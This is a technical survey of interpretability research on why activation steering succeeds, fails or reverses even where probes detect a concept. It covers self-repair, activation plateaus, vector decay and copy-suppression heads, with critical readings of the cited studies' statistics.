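A probe can detect a concept at a layer where changing the activations along a vector for that concept doesn't affect the output. The model may not have formed the concept yet, in which case the probe is detecting something that accompanies it, such as a particular word. The model may represent the concept in a form that the vector doesn't match. Or the concept may be a by-product that no later layer uses.

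As an example of a mismatched shape, suppose that two coordinates of a state are each 1 or −1, and that the concept is present when they are equal. The states with the concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so a steering vector built from the difference between the averages has length zero. An MLP block could still compute whether the coordinates are equal, and patching in (1, 1) in place of (1, −1) would change its result.

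A by-product can also exist alongside a copy that the model uses. Suppose the model stores the concept in both $a$ and $b$, and later layers use only $b$. A probe on $a$ is perfectly accurate, but adding to $a$ has no effect. A researcher who tested only $a$ might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

### The linear accessibility profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to tell such cases apart before steering. The method uses prompts with a known one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", and takes three measurements at every layer. The first is the accuracy of the logit lens, the share of prompts for which it ranks the right token $t_i$ first:

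$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max\left(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l^{(i)})\,W_U\right) = t_i\right]$$

The second, $A_{\text{mlp}}$, is the same share after a small neural network $f$ has corrected the state by replacing $h_l$ with $h_l + f(h_l)$. Billa trains this network on 80% of the prompts and calls $A_{\text{mlp}} - A_{\text{lin}}$ the probe gap. The table shows how the gap closes for simple arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers are numbered 0 to 25.

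| Layer | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 21 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 23 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

For the third measure, $\lambda$, Billa adds random vectors 1% as long as the state and records how much the logits change per unit of added length. Billa treats a high $\lambda$ as a sign of instability. But adding one unit of length changes a shorter state proportionally more, so norm growth alone would tend to make $\lambda$ fall with depth.

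The first two measures define three regimes.

| $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Diagnosis | Predicted result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept has not formed | No method works |
| High | Low | The concept has formed, but the unembedding cannot read it | Adding a difference of averages fails, though nonlinear methods might work |
| High | High | The unembedding can read the concept | Adding a difference of averages works |

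To test the predictions, Billa chose a target answer for each of five kinds of prompt, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector was the average state for prompts with that answer minus the average for the rest, and Billa added it to the states for the other prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at layer 13 raised the target's probability by at most 0.6 percentage points, while steering at layer 23 raised it by 24 points for arithmetic. A vector from London to Paris also had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

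Billa attributes the failures in the middle of the network to the second regime. At layer 15, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero for all five kinds of prompt, while $A_{\text{mlp}}$ was, according to Billa, above 0.7 for all of them. The paper's tables are consistent with this only for sequences, geography and arithmetic. For analogies and for changes to words, such as plurals, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ did not pass 0.5 until layers 19 and 20. By Billa's criteria, these two are closer to the first regime at layer 15, so their null results have a different explanation.

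### How well the profile predicts steering

Across Gemma's layers, the rank correlation between $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the kind of prompt. It was also positive for all three kinds of prompt that Billa tested in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But both quantities rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they had nothing else in common. After controlling for layer number, Billa found a correlation of 0.51 for all five kinds of prompt together, and the result for geography alone was not statistically significant. This control removes only a linear trend, and both curves stay near zero for most of the network and then rise steeply, so some of the remaining correlation may come from their shared shape.

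Billa compared 24 pairs of answers, such as Europe and Asia, to predict which concepts respond to steering at all. In five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Many concepts scored near zero on both measures, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Among concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

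Billa suggests that steering will fail if the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ is below 0.05 and will probably work if it is above 0.1. In Gemma, the pair "even" and "odd" reached 0.27, but steering added only 0.6 percentage points. Billa thinks this is because the vector doesn't point towards "odd". When the unembedding is applied to the vector, more than 13,000 other tokens rank above "odd". But the vector's length was also only 13.9, compared with 112.5 for Europe and Asia, where steering added 20 points. Billa added the vectors at their natural length, so a weak effect may be due to a short vector rather than a badly aligned one.

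The theory behind the profile is that steering adds the vector's own logits to those of the original state, which accounts only for the direct effect. A vector can also change the output through later layers, as the vector for the interval between two months did. A low $A_{\text{lin}}$ therefore suggests that a vector won't promote its token directly, but steering with it may still work.

The claim that models encode concepts nonlinearly in the second regime is also uncertain. Billa trained the nonlinear probe for the task, while the logit lens involves no training, so the gap between them could just mean that the concept lies along a direction the unembedding doesn't read. A linear probe trained for the same task would be a fairer comparison. Billa did train linear probes, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but they apparently only had to separate prompts with the target answer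 from the rest. For sequences, only 10 of 433 prompts had the target answer, so always choosing "the rest" would have been 98% accurate.

For geography, the nonlinear probe reached 100% accuracy while the model was right 60% of the time. Either the model fails to use much of the information it represents, or the probe learned some answers during its own training that the model doesn't represent.

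The profile requires one-token answers, so it doesn't directly apply to traits such as sycophancy. In an example about refusal, Billa replaced $A_{\text{lin}}$ with a measure of how well a direction separates harmful from harmless prompts. That measure is much closer to probe accuracy, which Billa elsewhere calls uninformative. All the results come from one author, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The profile is a quick first test for effects on single tokens, but a low score is weak evidence that a concept has no influence.

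### Layers that are easy to read and hard to steer

Even the layer where a probe works best can be a poor place to intervene. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared probing and steering in three models that process text, audio and images. The probes recognized five emotions, and the steering vectors were 12% as long as the state at each layer. A separate classifier rated the emotion in the text the model generated.

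| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

Adding the joy vector at the last layer of the Qwen model (layer 27) raised the classifier's probability of joy by 2 percentage points, the same as adding a random vector. Adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 55 points. The paper calls this a 26-fold gap, but that compares four layers with one. Adding the vector at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 15 points in the same test and 19 in a larger one. The ratio is also unreliable because the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero.

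The separation is clear in Qwen but less clear in the other models. In MiniCPM the order is reversed, and steering at four layers had no reliable effect, so the peak at layer 19 may be noise. The probing and steering curves were also positively correlated in the three models (0.36 to 0.55), so the probe carried some information about where steering works.

At Qwen's last layer, a vector can affect the output only directly, so it works only if it makes suitable words more likely. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues found almost no effect in the last layers, while Billa found large effects near the end. Billa built vectors from prompts with a particular answer and measured the probability of that answer. Wang and colleagues' emotion vectors were averages over whole inputs and had to change the tone of up to 80 generated tokens.

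Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar mismatch between the structure of a model's internal states and their influence on its output, this time in how Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later layers, the distance between two numbers' states closely followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, so 10 was about as far from 100 as 100 was from 1,000. Cacioli fitted a direction that predicts the logarithm and moved states along it while the model compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

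Intervening at layer 5, where the logarithmic structure was weaker, changed the answer probabilities by an average of 2.8 percentage points, 4.1 times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, where the structure was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. (The paper gives the change at layer 23 as 0.1 points in a table and 1.1 in the text.) The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral-7B, with ratios of 2.9 at layer 13 and 2.3 at layer 22.

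The late structure might be a by-product, but Cacioli also points out that the test covered only one direction. With 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, and later layers may use a different one. Cacioli also fitted the direction on digits, while the comparisons used other expressions. If Cacioli edited the states at the positions of the quantities, later positions may already have received the information by layer 23.

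### Features that matter to the probe but not to the model

A direction can affect the output even if most of the features that resemble it do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split each state into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the logit difference between "True" and "False" was to each feature's strength. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

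Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. All the outputs were still valid answers. The gap was smaller when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12% of answers, and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

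In a further comparison, they removed 16 features at a time and also measured how much this changed the probe's own reading.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High on both lists | 12% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5% | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 18% | 0.40 |
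| At random | 1% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Selecting features by both their direction and how active they were produced the most effective group. The probe therefore helped find influential features, but its weights alone were a poor guide. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the model does use something along that direction.

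Tiwari and colleagues tested one layer of one model. In the test where they recorded which way each answer flipped, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell. Removing the features biased the model towards "False" rather than making it honest.

### How much a null result rules out

A more complete intervention can work when changing a single direction does not. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". The correct answer to "Who leaves?" is John, but a model that picks the nearest noun will answer "Mary". Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered 25% of these questions correctly, while a probe on its internal states was right 90% of the time.

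Adding the probe's direction did not correct any of 18 wrong answers at any strength. It also did not change any of 14 right answers about sentences like "John told Mary to leave". Patching in whole states from other sentences did help. At layer 26, states from sentences where the model had answered correctly fixed wrong answers 37 percentage points more often than states from sentences where it had answered wrongly.

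Lu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the probe's direction to produce its output. However, they added the direction at layer 16, ten layers before the successful patch. A fair comparison would use both methods at the same layer. The direction also may not represent who leaves. In every model except the largest, the probe's accuracy on sentences like the one about John's promise dropped sharply when the verbs were absent from its training data, so it had apparently learned to recognize verbs such as "promised".

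Eighteen answers are also too few to exclude a modest effect. If the true chance of a flip is $r$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 18$, this is about 15%. With 100 answers and no flips, it would be about 3%.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, are more cautious about their null result. They asked models about cause and effect in invented worlds, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, a linear probe found the answer the prompt supported with at least 97% accuracy, while the models' "Yes" or "No" answers were right 35–53% of the time. They then changed a layer 27 state in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along a single direction related to the answer, and accuracy changed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

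Moving along the direction did not reliably change the model's answers. The paper calls this a "finite-power null" because, with 80 questions, the uncertainty was about 11 points either way, too large to tell whether there was a small effect. Removing the direction, however, cut the KL divergence between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version ("does A cause B?" and "does B cause A?") by 96%. Removing a random direction hardly changed this divergence, so the original direction is not simply a by-product.

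Ding and Zhang also patched the entire layer-27 state from ordinary questions into 42 questions that the model had got wrong, which corrected 57% of the answers. This shows that the state at that position can determine the answer. It doesn't show that the information the probe detects determines it, because patching this close to the end of the network tends to copy the donor question's own answer.

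*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studied the realization effect, in which people take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is only on paper or has been settled. A direction at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B separated the two cases on new prompts, but adding or subtracting it left the median bet unchanged. The average bet rose slightly both ways, which looks more like a general disturbance than an effect of the concept and makes the null result harder to interpret.

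Walsh and Barkett then asked the model whether the gain or loss was settled. Steering towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. If the vector barely changes the model's answer about the concept, the lack of change in betting is weak evidence that betting doesn't depend on the concept. This check used a slightly different vector and sometimes repeated the instructions, so its result is also tentative.

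### Checks to make, in order

1. Test the code with changes whose results are known, such as replacing the states at every position.
2. Make sure that the outcome has room to move. In Cacioli's original test, which used digits, the models were already right at least 97% of the time.
3. Calculate the smallest effect that the experiment could detect, and report the uncertainty interval instead of writing only "no effect".
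4. Try several strengths in both directions, with random vectors as a control.
5. Patch the whole state at the same layer and positions, using a donor prompt that differs only in the concept. If this works, the state carries the information and the vector probably misses it. If it also fails, the concept may not have formed there, later positions may already have read it, or later layers may be undoing the change.
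6. If the patch works, try other directions, including several at once. Test the probe on new wordings to find out whether it reads the concept or something that accompanies it.
7. Repeat the comparison at earlier and later layers, using the same method at each one.
8. Ask the model about the concept directly while steering. If its answer doesn't change, the vector may not be changing the concept at all.
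9. Remove the direction as well as adding it. If removal also does nothing, despite enough data and no sign that later layers compensate, the direction is probably a by-product for this behaviour on these prompts. Other directions may still carry the concept, and other behaviours may still depend on this one.

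## Null effects: changes that later layers undo

An intervention can also change the representation at one layer, but the change may fade before it reaches the output. Later blocks take the changed state as input, and what they add in response may cancel part of the change. The output then looks the same as if the model had never used the information. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to follow the change from layer to layer.

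### Self-repair after an ablation

Early evidence of such fading came from removing components. McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They tested each attention block in four steps:

1. They ran the prompt normally and recorded every block's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token.
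2. They replaced one attention block's output at the last position with its output on other prompts.
3. They let the later blocks recompute their outputs and recorded their direct effects again.
4. They added up the changes in the later blocks' direct effects. This sum is the compensation.

In most layers, removing a block lowered the top token's logit by less than the block's direct effect, which is how far the logit would fall if no later block reacted. It would have fallen further than that if later blocks had needed the missing output. Instead, later blocks partly compensated. For example, after the researchers removed the attention block in layer 18, the one in layer 20 contributed more than before. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less.

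After removals in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the compensation after early removals, and MLP blocks did almost all of it after removals at layer 23. Removing the last layers caused little compensation, since few blocks come after them. Early attention blocks have almost no direct effect, so this method can't detect whether later layers compensate for the loss of those blocks' indirect effects.

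Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. Where $\mathrm{DE}$ is the head's direct effect on the correct next token, they define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit. We therefore can't infer much about a single prompt from the average.

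Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after those heads. A head's output often points roughly the same way as the rest of the final state, so removing it makes the state shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, then

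$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit in the example is 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. This nearly matches the repair described above, although no later component has reacted to the loss. The size of the repair also depends on the outcome measure. The same rescaling would add only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3 between two tokens.

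Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they treat the average as rough. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead of the direct effect. In the example, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

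The effect on normalization also depends on the kind of ablation. When the researchers replaced the output of one attention head in Pythia-160M with zeros, the normalization divisor shrank on all of the selected tokens, compared with 91% when they substituted the head's output from other text. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization at its original value.

### Telling repair from redundancy

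A model may also keep its answer after an ablation because two components supported it all along. If head A adds 2 to the answer's logit, a later component B could behave in three ways.

| Case | B's contribution with A | B's contribution without A | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Backup | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Released opposition | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

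With redundancy, removing A lowers the answer's score by the full 2 points, and there is no self-repair. The answer may still rank first because B supports it, so a researcher who checks only the top token sees no effect.

In the other two cases, removing A produces the same small effect and the same self-repair of 1.4. In one, a backup component starts working only when A is missing, so the ablation understates what A normally contributes. In the other, released opposition, B normally cancels most of A's contribution and stops when A is removed. A's normal net contribution is only 0.6, which the ablation measures correctly.

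*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair can be opposition of this kind, which was present before the ablation and which the ablation released. Rushing and Nanda had found examples among the neurons of the last MLP block. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. In Pythia-160M, the neurons that compensated most differed between prompts, and none was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

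Removing a component can trigger backup and reduce opposition from later heads at the same time. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one after another. With each removal, backup components contributed more, while the opposition from heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero. When the researchers instead removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the input of selected later heads, the backup heads barely responded. Their response evidently depends on changes that reach them through other components, not just on the missing input.

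To separate repair from redundancy, a researcher can compare the total effect of ablating component A with the direct effect. If the total effect is −0.6 and the direct effect is −2, later layers compensated for part of the loss. If both are −2, there was no net repair. The researcher can then check whether each component that changed was inactive or working against A in the normal run. Removing A and a second component B together is less informative, because the model may fail to answer correctly whether B was redundant with A or a backup for it.

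### Activation plateaus

Later layers can also absorb a small change to a state from which nothing is missing. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last token's states after the first layer for two prompts, $A$ and $B$. They ran the first prompt with that state replaced by

$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in 50 values. At each one, they measured how far the state after the last layer had moved from its normal value.

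For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the final state hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The logit difference between the two predictions followed a similar curve. For prompts with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved at a fairly steady rate.

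The researchers call the flat parts stable regions (activation plateaus in later work). In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. Changing the state after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still had a clear jump. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

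A steering vector can therefore have no visible effect because it is too weak to leave the plateau. In that case, a plot of the effect against the vector's strength would start flat and then rise steeply. Testing each layer at only one weak strength could wrongly suggest that the early layers don't matter, since the plateau tends to be more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

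### Do plateaus correct errors?

One theory is that plateaus come from error correction. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions must overlap, and each active feature slightly interferes with others. To compute with these features, the model would need to suppress the interference while still responding to real features. Small changes along feature directions should then have more effect than changes along mixtures of them.

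Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the last token's state at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured the change at the second-to-last layer. For each pair of directions, they set a threshold at half the largest response that both could reach. They found the smallest rotation that crossed this threshold for each direction alone and for mixtures of the two.

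Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the sizes needed along each direction alone, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two parts of a mixture that just reaches the threshold. The researchers fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{x}{x_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{y}{x_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, an even mixture needs a total size of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. This is 1 when $p = 2$, so the mixture works as well as either direction alone. It is larger when $p$ is above 2, which means the model is less sensitive to the mixture. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B.

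| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between contrasting prompts | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Directions optimized for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Main directions of variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

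The differences between random prompts are the most demanding control because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only a consistent concept. The result for contrasting prompts held in five other models, at other layers and with other outcome measures. Rotating the directions from contrasting prompts towards random ones gradually lowered $p$ from about 2.4 to 2.0. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were somewhat misaligned. The values of $p$ measured in language models may therefore be too low because the candidate directions only approximate the real features.

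There is good evidence that the models treat these directions differently, but the difference is small. With $p = 2.3$, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction. By comparison, the most sensitive directions changed the output probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least sensitive ones.

The experiment doesn't establish that plateaus exist to correct errors. The threshold is half of a maximum, so even a curve without a flat part would cross it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could reflect a general robustness that the model acquired in training, or that later layers might move unusual states back towards usual ones without treating features separately.

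### Following an added vector

To measure fading directly, a researcher can run the model with and without a steering vector $\alpha\hat v$ and compare the states at the same position after each later layer $k$:

$$s_k = \frac{(h'_k - h_k)\cdot\hat v}{\alpha}$$

This share is 1 immediately after the vector is added. It falls only if the later blocks' outputs shift in the direction opposite to $\hat v$. If $s_k$ drops to 0.4, the later blocks have cancelled 60% of the vector. The angle between the two states is a weaker measure, because it can shrink as the stream's norm grows, even if the later blocks cancel none of the vector.

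In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate the emotions in short stories from 0 to 10, and steered it with the weights of a probe for happiness. When they steered at one layer, probes detected the effect there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings didn't change. When they steered across a range of seven or eight layers (the paper gives both numbers), the effect lasted until the output.

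The researchers attribute the fading to self-repair, but the added vector may have stayed in the stream while the later probes measured happiness along other directions. Steering at eight layers can also add eight times as much in total, so a fair comparison would include steering a single layer with a vector eight times as long. Vectors built from the difference between two averages did work at a single layer, so single-layer steering doesn't always fade, and the probe's weights may have been a poor choice of direction.

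### Does decay explain why late changes fail?

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added a concept vector to the tokens of one of ten sentences and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct which sentence contained the injected "thought". The model was right up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but no better than chance (10%) when they added it at layers 11 to 20. The injected vector's projection onto its original direction decayed exponentially over later layers, which shows that later blocks counteracted it. They conclude that late injections fail partly because the network removes them before they can influence the answer.

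Decay alone would make vectors added at late layers less likely to fail than those added early, because fewer layers remain to undo them. If every layer preserves 90% of a vector, about 5% of a vector added after layer 2 is left after the remaining 29 layers, compared with about 31% of a vector added after layer 20, which has 11 layers remaining. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) also reports self-correcting behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B mainly in its lower layers, which makes decay an even less likely reason for late failures.

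Hahami and colleagues' second explanation fits better. They suggest that the model needs many layers to turn the injected signal into an answer. In a version with five sentences, where chance is 20%, they added the vector at layer 2 and used the logit lens to read the answer at later layers. The answer was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Adding the vector at layer 20 leaves few layers for this process.

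Two features of the design also put late injections at a disadvantage. The vector had the same length at every layer, but Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations in this model grow with depth, so the vector was relatively weaker in later layers. The researchers also added it at the sentence's tokens, so it could reach the answer only through attention in the remaining layers, and a late injection left fewer of them. A better test would scale the vector to the norm of the activations and restore it to full strength after every later layer, which would rule out decay as the reason if late injections still failed.

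In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a study of hardware faults, Huang, Di and Li (2026) found a different pattern across layers. They flipped single bits in the internal values of Phi-3.5-mini, a 32-layer model, while it processed the last token of the prompt. The model correctly answered 85.2% of the questions in ARC, a science exam, without faults, 81.3–82.2% with a fault in one of the first 29 layers, and 80.2–80.4% with a fault in one of the last three.

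Huang and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers can correct faults. Any such correction is very incomplete, because early faults still lower performance by three to four percentage points, only one or two points less than late faults do. The researchers held the bit's position constant rather than the size of the error, so the faults in different layers may not have been equally severe.

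Token position explains why late changes did the most harm in this study but had no effect in the sentence experiment. Unlike a late vector at an earlier token, a late fault at the last token can reach the output directly. Correction by later layers could explain why late faults did slightly more harm, but not why late vectors had no effect.

### Recovery in the generated text

A model can also overcome steering during a long answer, even if no later layer removes the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began a lesson on probability by discussing standing and sitting, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and returned to probability.

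This model restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Telling it to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

Off-topic text can trigger a correction even when there is no steering vector to detect. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering, so continued steering makes corrections less successful.

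The reason the steered model stays on topic afterwards is less clear. The researchers compared text from 447 successful recoveries with new text that the model wrote under the same steering after an on-topic opening of matched length. The recoveries scored 54.5 out of 100 for relevance and the new text scored 30.4, while steered text without an opening scored 8.7. On-topic context accounts for about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that internal mechanisms might explain some of the rest, but selection could also contribute, because they chose the 447 cases for having recovered.

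Explicit corrections this rare can't explain a null result averaged over many responses, although the method misses recoveries that lack a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". If an intervention changes the next-token logits but not a judge's score for the whole answer, researchers should score the beginning and end of the answer separately. An effect that is strong at first and then disappears suggests that the model recovered while writing the answer, not that later layers cancelled the vector.

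## Negative effects: changes that push the output the wrong way

An intervention can move the output in the direction opposite to what the researcher intended. Later layers can cause this if they respond to the intervention with a larger opposing change. But a negative score can also come from the way the researcher measures the effect, even if the output moved as intended.

### Negative scores without a reversal

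Ganguli and Moraffah found a negative effect at the last layer. Their score measures how much closer a patch brings the next-token probabilities to those of the donor run, so it is negative whenever the patched output is farther from the donor's than the unpatched output was, whichever way the probabilities moved. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 60% and 40% in the recipient run and 50% each in the donor run, so the patch should raise B's probability. The absolute differences between the two runs add up to 0.2. The table shows three patched outputs whose differences from the donor run add up to 0.6, so each scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

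| Patched output | A | B | Other tokens | Distance score | Change in logit of B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 80% | 20% | 0% | −0.4 | −0.98 |
| Overshoot | 20% | 80% | 0% | −0.4 | +1.79 |
| Incoherence | 35% | 35% | 30% | −0.4 | +0.41 |

Only the first patch makes the model favour A. The second pushes the output too far towards B, and the third makes unrelated tokens likely. The logit difference between A and B shows which patch truly reverses the output, and a low combined probability of A and B shows which one makes it incoherent.

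A widening gap between two probabilities can also mislead, because it doesn't show which of them changed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Most did little better than chance, although probes at the word's last token usually found the right count more than 80% of the time. The researchers used the logit lens to measure the probability of the model's answer minus that of the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap widened by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP block, 9 at the last attention block and 8 at the last MLP block. The researchers conclude that these blocks suppress the right answer.

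However, the gap also widens if a block promotes the wrong answer and does not affect the right one. Qwen almost always answered "1", and the last layer made that answer much more likely. The researchers also measured the gap only on questions the model got wrong, where the gap has to be positive by the end.

Datta and colleagues' patching experiment gives better evidence, because it uses logit differences and prompts where the model favours the right answer. When they copied one late attention head's output from the original run into a run with a different word or letter, the model's output moved away from the original answer by about 10–15% of the difference between the runs. However, they gave scores further from zero more weight when they averaged. For example, with four scores of +0.1 and one of −0.3, the ordinary average would be +0.02, but theirs would be −0.07.

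Coding errors can also produce misleading effects. In the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the code reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified. The corrected version includes a check that patching nothing leaves the output unchanged.

### Components that oppose a prediction

McGrath and colleagues, who found late MLP blocks that lower the top token's logit, describe a simple case called erasure, in which an earlier component adds $x$ and a later one adds $-x$. More generally, if later components respond to an added $x$ by subtracting $kx$, the total effect is

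$$(1-k)\,x$$

The response weakens the effect if $k$ is between 0 and 1, cancels it if $k$ is 1, and reverses it only if $k$ is larger than 1. After ablations past layer 13 in their model, later blocks on average made up for only part of the loss, so the response weakened the effects without reversing them.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one opposing component in detail, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come next. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct continuation, "war", more likely.

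To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers kept its output only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered those tokens' own logits. On ordinary web text, this reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence.

Whether the head helps depends on the prompt. If a text mentions John and Mary and then continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the head makes the right answer, "John", less likely because that name has already appeared. Across ordinary text, however, the head reduces prediction error, so researchers who studied only such prompts would see only its harmful effect. The head also reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it.

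A head like this could also weaken the effect of a steering vector that promotes a word already in the text. The head can reduce the stronger prediction only if the researcher adds the vector before layer 10, because a vector added later doesn't reach the head's input. The vector's total effect could therefore differ between the two depths even though its direct effect is the same.

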